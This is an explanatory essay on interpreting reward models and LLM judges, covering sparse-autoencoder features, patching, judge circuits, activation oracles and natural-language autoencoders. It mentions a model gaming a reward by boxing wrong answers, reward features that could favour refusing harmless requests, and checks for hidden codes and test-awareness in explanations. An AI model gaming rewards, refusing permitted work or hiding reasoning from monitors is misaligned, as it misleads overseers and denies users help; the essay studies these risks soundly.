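Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the use of stand-ins to explain black-box models that make important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that if an explanation always agreed with the model, people could decide with the explanation and wouldn't need the model. Any other explanation is wrong about some inputs, and its readers can't tell which ones.

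Rudin wants people to use models that are simple enough to read in the first place. She argues that such models need not be less accurate, at least when the data come in meaningful columns such as age or income. One of her examples uses three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used.

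Text has no such columns, and nobody has written three rules that separate good advice about cooked rice from bad, so an evaluator that has to read free text will probably need an opaque model. Rudin's argument also applies better to explanations that stand in for a model than to other kinds. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier was not meant to replace the classifier, but it still showed that the classifier relied on the word "Posting".

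Another objection is that a model can be made of readable rules or features and still be too big to read. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a very large linear model or a long list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Some developers compromise by using a neural network to process the text but keeping the last step, which turns the network's output into a score, simple enough for people to inspect.

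### Checklists and named scores

The last step in checklist scoring is adding up the points. For the question about cooked rice, an answer might get 3 points for saying to cool the rice quickly, 2 for giving a safe storage time, and −5 for suggesting that rice can stay out overnight. Anyone can see that an answer got only 2 points because it gave a safe storage time but didn't say to cool the rice quickly. Attributions to words can't show that an omission lowered the score. A developer who disagrees with the weights can change them.

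An LLM judge usually still makes the yes-or-no decisions. If it decides that an answer gives a safe storage time, the reader has to trust it or check the answer. Checking one narrow claim is much easier than checking "more thorough", but Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even in yes-or-no judgments. Computer programs can check some items, such as whether an answer avoids commas. An answer also gets no credit for a good point that the people who wrote the list didn't think of.

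Multi-objective reward models do something similar without asking a judge separate questions. ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang, Wei Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts 19 ratings for an answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network looks at the prompt and decides how much each rating should count. The reward is

*R* = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) × (*rᵢ* − *λᵢ* *v*)

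where *rᵢ* is a rating, *gᵢ*(*x*) is its weight for prompt *x*, and *v* is the verbosity rating. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. ArmoRM's designers chose each *λᵢ* so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on a reference set of answers.

A developer can therefore see that most of an answer's reward comes from its "correctness" rating. But that rating is a weighted sum of the network's activations, fitted to ratings in the training data. If the raters were impressed by headings and bullet points, the model may have learned to give formatted answers higher correctness ratings. The designers included the verbosity correction to address this kind of problem, but it deals only with the bias they had in mind. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, and add that having every training answer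 rated on several scales is expensive.

### Sparse autoencoders and SARM

Zhang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to look for readable parts inside the network instead of specifying them in advance. At each token, a language model such as Llama 3 8B represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. Each activation usually helps represent many unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret on its own. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

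The encoder turns the activations **x** into feature strengths **z**, and the decoder tries to rebuild **x** from them:

**z** = TopK(**E**(**x** − **b**))

**x̂** = **D** **z** + **b**

**E** and **D** are tables of learned weights, and **b** is a learned offset. TopK keeps the *K* largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between **x** and **x̂**. Since only a few features may be active at once, the autoencoder does best if each one captures something that recurs across many texts. This may be something a person can name, but nothing in the training requires it.

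For the 8B model, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any text. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the last token of sentences from web pages, because they wanted features that describe whole passages rather than single words. They then built a reward model, SARM, in three steps. They cut off the top half of the language model, attached the encoder to the middle layer, and trained one weight *wᵢ* per feature, together with the layers below the encoder, on about 80,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The reward is

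*r* = Σ *zᵢ* *wᵢ*

Features don't interact in this final sum, so each one contributes exactly *zᵢ* *wᵢ*, and there is only one sensible way to divide the reward among them. This avoids a difficulty with SHAP and LIME, because nobody has to choose a baseline or decide what it means to remove a word.

Making SARM readable didn't seem to reduce its accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, SARM scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 66.5 for ArmoRM. A version with random weights in place of the trained encoder scored 68.4. Rudin might find this somewhat encouraging, but SARM is readable only from the features onwards. A network with about four billion parameters still determines which features are active. The layers below the encoder also kept changing during reward training while the encoder stayed fixed, so features that were distinct in the original model may have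 become less distinct.

### Do the features mean what their labels say?

Readers need labels to make sense of a list of 192 numbered contributions, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the labels. They gave it passages that activated a feature, and it described what the passages had in common and rated how consistent they were. They didn't give it passages that left the feature inactive, so it couldn't detect when a label was too broad.

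Some of the published labels don't seem to fit their own examples. Feature 60427, "Ethical considerations", raises the reward, but one of its three example passages is the closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Similar pleasantries appear under another rewarded feature, "Guidance and support". If these features respond partly to polite endings, SARM is rewarding politeness where someone reading the labels would think it rewards ethics or guidance. The label "Derogatory and offensive" belongs to a feature whose examples include a mild joke about tourists in a bar. The same sentence about reusable code illustrates both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". These are only a few examples, and a feature can be broadly right and still have some odd ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that the training doesn't guarantee features that match human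 concepts.

They tested a feature's meaning mainly by changing its weight. They multiplied the weight of the feature most strongly associated with safe answers by a constant. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety prompts went up, while rewards for everything else in RewardBench 2 hardly changed. So the feature was active mainly where they expected.

But a safe answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal, and a feature that detects refusals would give the same result. Raising that feature's weight could also reward a model for refusing to help the cook with the fish. The comparison group might not reveal this, because it combined the rejected answers to safety prompts with all the answers about other topics. A better test would examine refusals of harmless requests separately.

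Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how features can have a convincing label but track something else. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning, and called them good and bad reasoning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these texts and kept the features that best distinguished the two groups. The groups had a silhouette score of 0.79 on those features, but only 0.005 on all 16,384 features. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items are much closer to their own group than to the other.

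Nagilla and colleagues selected the features because they separated the good solutions from the bad ones, so the high score was partly guaranteed and does not show that the features represent good reasoning. The groups also differed in more obvious ways. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, and the median length was 1,211 words for the good solutions and 453 for the bad ones. A simple classifier that used only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer ranked a random good solution above a random bad one about 70% of the time. A classifier that counted words and phrases did so 83% of the time. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all.

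Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete, but their evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion. When they removed the answer and structure cues from the text, the word-counting classifier did just as well, so the groups must differ in vocabulary in other ways too. The 70% figure is also uncertain, with a spread of 20 points either way. The experiment does show that surface features of the text can separate the groups without reference to the quality of the reasoning. The features came from a language model rather than a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that SARM has the same problem.

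SARM's label "Calculations and programming" may not describe its feature accurately. The feature has one of the largest positive weights that Zhang and colleagues report, and two of its three examples end by announcing a boxed answer, so it might respond to calculation, to a finished answer, or to both. An auditor with access to the model's weights could replace the last line of a correct solution with an ordinary closing sentence, then add a boxed answer to the end of an unrelated text. Deleting the solution's last line would be a poorer test because SARM computes the reward only at the last token, and the deletion would remove the closing sentence there as well as the box. If the feature weakened when the box was removed and strengthened when one was added, "finished answer" would be the better label, and a model trained on this reward could earn it by putting a wrong answer in a box.

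## Does looking inside an evaluator show what caused its score?

A reward model's score is a sum even without a sparse autoencoder, so anyone with the weights can divide the score among the parts of the network. Nadaf (2026) presents a software library for doing this in *reward-lens* and tries it on two reward models, ArmoRM and one from Skywork. The Skywork model is based on Llama 3.1 8B and has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately.

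### Splitting the score by layer

For each token, the network keeps a running list of 4,096 numbers. The list starts as the token's embedding **e**, and every component adds its own output to it. After the last layer, the list is

**h** = **e** + Σ (**a**ₗ + **m**ₗ)

where **a**ₗ and **m**ₗ are the outputs of the attention component and the MLP in layer *l*. The reward is the usual weighted sum **w** · **h** at the last token, here plus a constant *b*. Substituting the sum for **h** gives

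*r* = **w** · **e** + Σ (**w** · **a**ₗ + **w** · **m**ₗ) + *b*

Each term is one component's contribution to the reward. As with SARM, the split needs no baseline, and the calculation takes about ten seconds for a pair of answers. However, the network rescales **h** before applying **w**, by a factor that depends on all the components together, so the split is exact only if that factor stays fixed.

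By this measure, the reward comes mostly from the end of the network. In both models, the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety or correctness. When Nadaf added up the contributions layer by layer, the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers in the Skywork model reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

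This doesn't show that the judgment is made in the last layers. Suppose layer 2 of a hypothetical reward model detects that an answer is long and stores this in numbers to which **w** gives no weight. Layer 30 then uses those numbers to add 3 points to the score. Layer 30 is credited with all 3 points and layer 2 with none, even though layer 30 could not have added them without layer 2.

### Activation patching

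Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activations. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and saves the activations, then reruns it on the first input with one component's activations replaced by those from the second. The change in the score is that component's effect.

In the invented model, patching layer 2 with activations from a short answer removes the 3 points, so layer 2 has an effect of 3 even though it contributes nothing. Conversely, if layer 31 adds the 3 points whenever layer 30 doesn't, patching layer 30 doesn't change the score, even though layer 30 still contributes 3.

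Activations can be patched in either direction. Putting the rejected answer's activations into the run on the preferred answer shows what the preferred answer loses without that component, while patching the other way shows what the component adds to the rejected answer. The two results can differ for the same reason that removing length from the full answer and adding it to the bare one gave different figures for the three-trait judge. A third option, setting the activations to zero, needs no second text but may put the network in a state that no text would produce.

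### Do contributions predict effects?

Nadaf compared the contribution and the effect of all 64 components in each model, using one pair of answers for each quality. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that components with larger contributions always had larger effects.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
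| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

For the Skywork model's helpfulness pair, the final MLP contributed the most, 5.60 points, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP had the largest effect, 30.31 points. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since other parts of the network can make up for a missing late MLP but not for a missing early one.

Redundancy can't explain the result for the final MLP, because no later component can compensate for it. Replacing its output at the last token with its output for the other answer should change the reward by the difference between its two contributions, apart from the rescaling. That difference appears to be 5.60, so the patch should have changed the reward by about that much.

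A likelier cause is how the library lines up the two answers. It matches tokens by position from the start and stops where the shorter text ends. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its original activations, and the model computes the reward from that token alone. Patching the final MLP then has no effect, since the score doesn't depend on its output at earlier tokens.

The figure for the first MLP is also hard to interpret. Patching it across the whole answer replaces much of the information that later layers receive about the words. This is close to replacing the text, so it should matter more than changing one late component. But replacing the text completely would change the reward only by the gap between the two answers, which averaged 6.4 points for helpfulness pairs. The patch's effect was nearly five times that, which suggests that it did more than swap one answer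 for the other. The embeddings still came from one answer while the MLP's output came from the other, so the later layers were probably processing a mixture that no real text would produce.

Another problem with the ArmoRM results is that they describe a score ArmoRM doesn't produce. Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 sets of weights instead of the prompt-dependent weighting.

Contributions and effects are different quantities, but these six pairs don't show how much they usually differ. Nadaf warns that each correlation describes a single example. A better test would use many pairs of answers of the same length that differ in only a few words, so that each patch replaces a token's activations with those of its counterpart.

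### When the inside and the outside disagree

Nadaf also looked for traits inside the reward models. The library compares activations for texts that have a trait, such as verbosity, with activations for texts that lack it. The difference gives a direction, which the library adds to the activations in varying amounts to test how the reward changes.

Adding any of the six directions raised the Skywork model's reward, including confidence (by 0.77 points per unit added) and hedging (by 0.71). Since these traits are near-opposites, the directions probably have something else in common, such as a general difference between the two sets of texts. Each effect was almost exactly proportional to how closely the direction lined up with **w**, so the intervention added little to what the weights already showed.

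Counterfactual tests on the same model gave different results. Adding the "verbosity" direction raised the reward by 0.91 points per unit, but longer versions of the same answer scored lower. Adding the "agreement" direction raised it by 1.00 per unit, but answers that flatteringly agreed with a false claim scored much lower than honest corrections. Confident versions also scored lower. The tests used only two or three pairs for each trait, and agreeing is not always flattery, so they don't prove the directions wrong. But an auditor who relied on the directions would look for a bias toward long-winded answers in a model that may penalize them. Scoring a few hundred more edited answers would settle the question without interpreting the model's activations.

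### When the fast version of patching fails

Patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair of answers, and studying individual neurons would mean patching many thousands of components. Researchers therefore often use a fast approximation called attribution patching. Despite its name, it estimates the effects of patching, not each component's contribution to the sum.

Let *M* be the score as a function of one component's activations **a**, and let **δ** be the change the patch makes to them. Activation patching measures *M*(**a** + **δ**) − *M*(**a**) by running the model again. Attribution patching estimates this difference as ∇*M* · **δ**, the gradient multiplied by the change. One backward pass computes the gradients for every component.

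The estimate is accurate if the score changes linearly with the patch. Suppose instead that the score is *a*³ and the patch raises *a* from 1 to 3. The true change is 27 − 1 = 26. The slope at *a* = 1 is 3, so the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6. Correcting for how fast the slope is changing adds ½ × 6 × 2² = 12, which brings the estimate to 18. Dividing the patch into two steps and correcting each one gives 24, and five steps give 25.7.

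Zhang and Wang (2026) applied this correction to language models in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For a component with many activations, the correction is ½ **δ**ᵀ*H***δ**, where *H* describes how the gradient changes as the activations change. It takes one more backward pass per component. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and the fact task is to complete a factual statement.

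| Model and task | Fast estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

For Pythia, the patch was so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. The five-step version fixed this. On facts, neither version helped much, and the errors stayed at about half the range of the true effects.

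Most of the error in these estimates comes from how the later layers respond to the patch, not from the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and that the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's curvature gave errors above 750%. So an auditor can't tell which estimates to trust by examining one component at a time.

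The proposed warning score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate. A score near 1 means the correction could cancel the estimate or double it. In one test on Pythia, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. False alarms only add computation, because the next step is to correct or measure the flagged components. In GPT-2, one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention component) had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task but came 27th in the fast ranking. The warning score flagged it, and the correction raised it to 12th.

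The fact task may need a different approach. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a few components exactly and use the errors in those components' estimates to adjust the rest. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so shifting all the estimates by the same amount improves most of them. This reduced the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. A component's error also tends to be similar from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned from a separate set of prompts reduced the error in components' estimated average effects on the fact task by 75% to 79%. These averages help an auditor who wants to know how a model usually behaves, but they don't explain one disputed score.

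None of these experiments involved an evaluator, and Zhang and Wang changed only one token at a time. Swapping whole answers would usually change the activations more, and the error left after a one-step correction can grow with the cube of that change. The fast method may therefore be least reliable on the comparisons an auditor of a reward model would most naturally make.

### The circuits of an LLM judge

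Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a version of attribution patching to investigate why a judge can give conflicting verdicts on the same text when the prompt asks for a different kind of answer. In their example, Gemma 3 12B rates the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar. The two verdicts could be consistent, since a judge might say "Yes" only from 4 upwards, but a user can't tell from a 3 that the other prompt would produce a "No".

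The researchers studied five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged the grammar of sentences, whether one statement followed from another, the similarity of two sentences, the helpfulness of answers and the positivity of reviews. For each task, the researchers paired a text that deserved a high rating with one of the same length that deserved a low rating, which avoids the alignment problem in Nadaf's comparison. They used the model's expected rating as its score. This is the average of the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each. A model that gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 3 has an expected rating of 3.6.

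The researchers first used the fast approximation to rank the connections between components. Gemma 3 12B had about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task alone. To check the ranking, they ran the model on one text of a pair and set the top-ranked connections to the values they had for the other text. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, changing at most 200 connections this way recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating between the two texts. Changing randomly chosen connections recovered almost none of it.

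There were four exceptions. Recovery stayed near zero for Gemma 3 12B on helpfulness and reviews. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose slowly on logic and peaked at about 40% on reviews. Real interventions confirmed the 21 successes, so errors in the approximation can't have produced them, but the ranking may still have missed other important connections.

Restoring a few connections inside an evaluator can recover its verdict even if those connections didn't produce it. For Gemma 3 27B on helpfulness, five connections deep in the network were enough. Restoring connections just before the output is close to restoring the verdict itself. Patching the first layer has a similar problem, because it is close to replacing the text.

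### A shared evaluator and separate formatters

To find where the formats diverge, Feldhus and colleagues traced the connections again with yes-or-no questions (or similar labels) about the same texts. They call the connections both formats use the "latent evaluator", and the connections only one format uses that format's "task formatter". In Gemma 3 12B, for example, 17 attention heads mattered for judging grammar: three for both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for yes-or-no answers. On this account, the model forms one judgment and then converts it into the requested format, and the inconsistency arises during the conversion.

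One test of this account disabled the shared components by setting their outputs to zero. If they are specialized for judging, the model should lose its judgment but keep most of its knowledge. In four of the five models, with one marginal exception, this damaged answers to knowledge questions less than disabling the same number of randomly chosen components. The damage could still be large. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 78% to 48% on clinical questions, though random removals lowered it further, to 20%. The fifth model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random removals, so in that model the parts used for judging are also needed for knowledge.

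The random removals are an imperfect control because they could include the earliest layers, without which a network can do very little. With Qwen2.5 14B, disabling two random MLPs left 63% of clinical answers correct on average, but the standard deviation over three draws was 31 points, so the damage varied widely between draws. Removing random components from the same depth as the shared ones would be a fairer comparison. For the judging tasks, the appendix also describes a different intervention, which replaced the connections' values with those from the oppositely rated text. That should disrupt a judgment even if the connections only transmit it.

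In a more direct test, the researchers tried to transfer a judgment from one format to the other. They saved the shared components' activations from a prompt that the model had rated close to 5. They then inserted these activations into a prompt in the other format that had received a negative verdict, and counted how often the verdict became positive.

| Model | Grammar | Logic | Similarity | Reviews | Helpfulness |
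|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 4% | – | 0% | 22% |

The results for Qwen2.5 7B are strong evidence for a shared judgment. The verdicts changed to "Yes" or "Entailment", never to "5", so the inserted activations carried more than an instruction to write a particular digit. But in 11 of the 24 combinations, fewer than a tenth of the verdicts changed. Feldhus and colleagues think this is mostly because the formatters fail to accept the inserted judgment, especially when there are three possible labels, as in the logic task. They acknowledge that the supposedly shared activations may also depend on the format. This test alone can't refute the theory of a shared evaluator if every failed transfer can be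 attributed to a fragile formatter.

They also give evidence from steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations, as Nadaf did. A direction taken from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5 7B's average logic rating from 2.75 to 4.94. In Gemma 3 12B, random directions of the same size lowered the ratings in all 20 runs, so the choice of direction mattered. But directions taken from yes-or-no prompts did not steer ratings in any of the five models. A direction that represented only "write a 5" would also work across subjects but not across formats. The transfer results are evidence against that interpretation for Qwen2.5 7B, but much weaker evidence against it for the other models.

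The circuit diagram also depends on the data and method researchers use to trace it. When they traced Gemma 3 27B's grammar circuit separately on two halves of the data, only 34% of the top connections found in either half appeared in both, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5 7B. Less than 7% would be expected by chance. In a small comparison on the logic task, the original method shared only 2% to 3% of its connections with ACDC, a method that tests connections one at a time. This overlap was still well above chance, and the methods agreed more on which components mattered. An auditor can be more confident that judging relies on the middle and late layers than that it relies on any particular connection.

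### Does the explanation lead to a repair?

Even with these doubts, an auditor can use this kind of explanation because it locates a fault and predicts what would repair it. Comparing only the outputs, a 3 and a "No", doesn't show whether the model judged the sentences differently or expressed one judgment in two ways. If the fault is in how the model translates its judgment into an output, training it to recognize similar sentences would be wasted effort, but reading the judgment before translation should help.

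Feldhus and colleagues looked inside evaluator models by reading each model's judgment from a single direction in its activations. They found the direction using the model's own ratings, without human labels. For four of the five models, these readings correlated better with human preferences on helpfulness than the model's written ratings did, but the largest gain was only from 0.276 to 0.298.

The expected rating is a simpler fix than the internal reading. It uses the probabilities of all five ratings instead of just the most likely one. It correlated better with human labels than the internal reading did in 13 of 15 comparisons, which covered similarity, reviews and helpfulness, and both exceptions involved Llama. These comparisons measure accuracy, but the original problem was inconsistency. To test whether the internal reading fixes that, the researchers would have to check whether it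 stays the same when the prompt asks for a yes or no instead of a rating.

The expected rating also has the advantage that an auditor needs only the probabilities of the rating tokens to compute it, which some closed models provide. Splitting a reward by layer, patching, attribution patching and tracing circuits all require the weights. Nadaf points out that no such tool can examine the private reward models that frontier companies use in training.

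## What happens when the explainer is itself an AI model?

Patching and circuit tracing produce tables of numbers that are hard to interpret without a specialist. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe a network's activations in plain English. An auditor can read these descriptions easily, but they come from another opaque model and need to be checked. A third language model often does the checking, and its judgments need to be checked too.

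### When the regress matters

The regress of AI models explaining AI models does no harm if an explanation makes a prediction that an auditor can test without trusting its author. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example from earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis of its internals suggested that it first represented "Texas" and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the analysis had been wrong, this test would probably have exposed the error, whether a person or a model had written the analysis.

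Problems arise when the check depends on the explanation, or when no available test could show that the explanation is wrong. Suppose a tool reports that a model believes it is being tested. Researchers can make the prompt more realistic and see whether the tool reports this belief less often. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would produce the same result.

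### Feature labels written by a language model

Sparse autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), so nobody can label them all by hand. A language model usually writes the labels after reading passages that activate each feature, as GPT-4o did for SARM. To check a label, a second model reads it and predicts where the feature will be active in other text. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces this method to work from 2023, in which GPT-4 labelled single neurons.

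This check is better than asking the second model whether the label sounds right, because it tests that model's predictions against the feature's real activations. But a label can score well by describing something that usually accompanies what the feature responds to. If SARM's "Ethical considerations" feature actually detects polite endings, its label will still score well where ethical advice tends to end politely, but poorly elsewhere.

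*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) feeds a feature's direction straight into a language model, instead of having it read passages, and the model completes the phrase "The target concept is:". The model learns this by reproducing reference labels, so it could also learn their mistakes.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one from a copy of the model they want to study. To ask whether a film review is positive, they take activations from the original model as it reads the review. They then give the oracle a few question marks as placeholders, followed by "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add an activation **v** from the original model to the oracle's own activation **h**, after scaling it to the same size:

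**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a chatbot was following, such as what tone it had to adopt, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the ones the activations came from. Training takes only about 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion parameters.

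The researchers know the right answer to every training question because they have the text. Auditors want to ask questions whose answers nobody knows, which requires the oracle to generalise. Karvonen and colleagues warn that its guesses are often wrong and that it will usually answer even when its confidence is low, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty.

An oracle can also give a correct answer that reveals little about the model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that. If asked whether length affected a judge's verdict, such an oracle would give the answer that any reader might guess from the two texts.

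### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for questions with known answers. Their method uses two models adapted from the one under study. The verbalizer turns an activation **h** into a few short passages of English, *z*. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

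*L* = E ‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output.

The two models first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and penalizes it for drifting too far from its earlier style. The reconstructions capture 30–40% of the variation in activations after the first stage and 60–80% after the second.

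Reconstruction works as an automatic check, but a description can pass it without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the practice stage, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the final version for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the verbalizer was probably not using a hidden code.

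False statements are a bigger problem. For a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The mistake could still help the reconstructor, because it points to the right dynasty. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The experiments support this, since the verbalizer made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which training didn't reduce. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims on the right topic mattered more than unrelated ones.

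*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the usual score with one from a reconstructor that wasn't trained alongside the verbalizer, and checks each claim in a description separately. An independent reconstructor should be unable to decode a private code. A false claim on the right topic could still help it, which is a reason to check each claim.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the autoencoder's descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods. The company did this when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model wrote any of it, which led researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. This check was independent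 of the autoencoder, because the data would have been faulty whatever the autoencoder had produced.

### Testing the tools on behaviour nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether all three tools help a reader predict what a model will do. They needed many odd behaviours with known causes, so they built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps.

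1. The model under study responds 30 times to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. Opus investigates the cause by editing the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collecting 30 new responses each time. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
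4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support Opus's explanation, and the pipeline drops the weaker investigations.

In one prompt, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max - 1, then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9 or made the equivalent mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

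Opus suspected that the parameter names were causing the mistake. When it renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the program alone, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. With "upper" and "lower", Gemma made it in about 57% of responses. Showing Gemma the function without the surrounding program made little difference, which ruled out the surrounding program as the cause. Gemma was apparently relying on what "max" and "min" usually mean instead of following the arithmetic.

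Opus's written account of this case is less reliable than its experiments. The account lists as refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to stay helpful, because Gemma still made the mistake in 43% of responses when the prompt asked for bugs. But the original rate was 87%, so the request halved the error, which hardly refutes the idea. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these accounts to be partly wrong and take all their evaluation labels from the measured changes.

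This keeps the chain of models checking other models short. The labels depend on Sonnet's yes-or-no answers, but anyone can check those by reading 30 responses and counting. An LLM judge's responses are already verdicts, so an auditor could count them without a third model to label them.

### The tools did not improve predictions

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the frequency by at least 50 points and false if it had moved it by at most 15. They then filtered out claims with vague causes, results that didn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

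A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the other versions of the test, it could also call one of the tools up to five times. The table shows the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, and includes results for two other predictors.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With labelled features |
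|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool did better than reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. More tool calls didn't help Opus, and neither did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3 8B, whether or not it reasoned before answering.

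The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 true claims, the autoencoder's output stated the causal link for three, or 0.6%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to the information the predictor already had from the transcript.

The missing links also biased the predictor. When the autoencoder changed one of Opus's answers, it moved the answer towards "this edit has no effect" more than four times in five. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Opus seems to have assumed that a feature didn't matter if the tool didn't mention it. A human auditor could easily make the same mistake, as with Claude 3 Haiku's omission of dates.

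Sometimes the output was misleading. In one case from an earlier run, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned listing famous streamers. This plausible explanation led the predictor to the wrong answer on a claim it had got right from the transcript alone.

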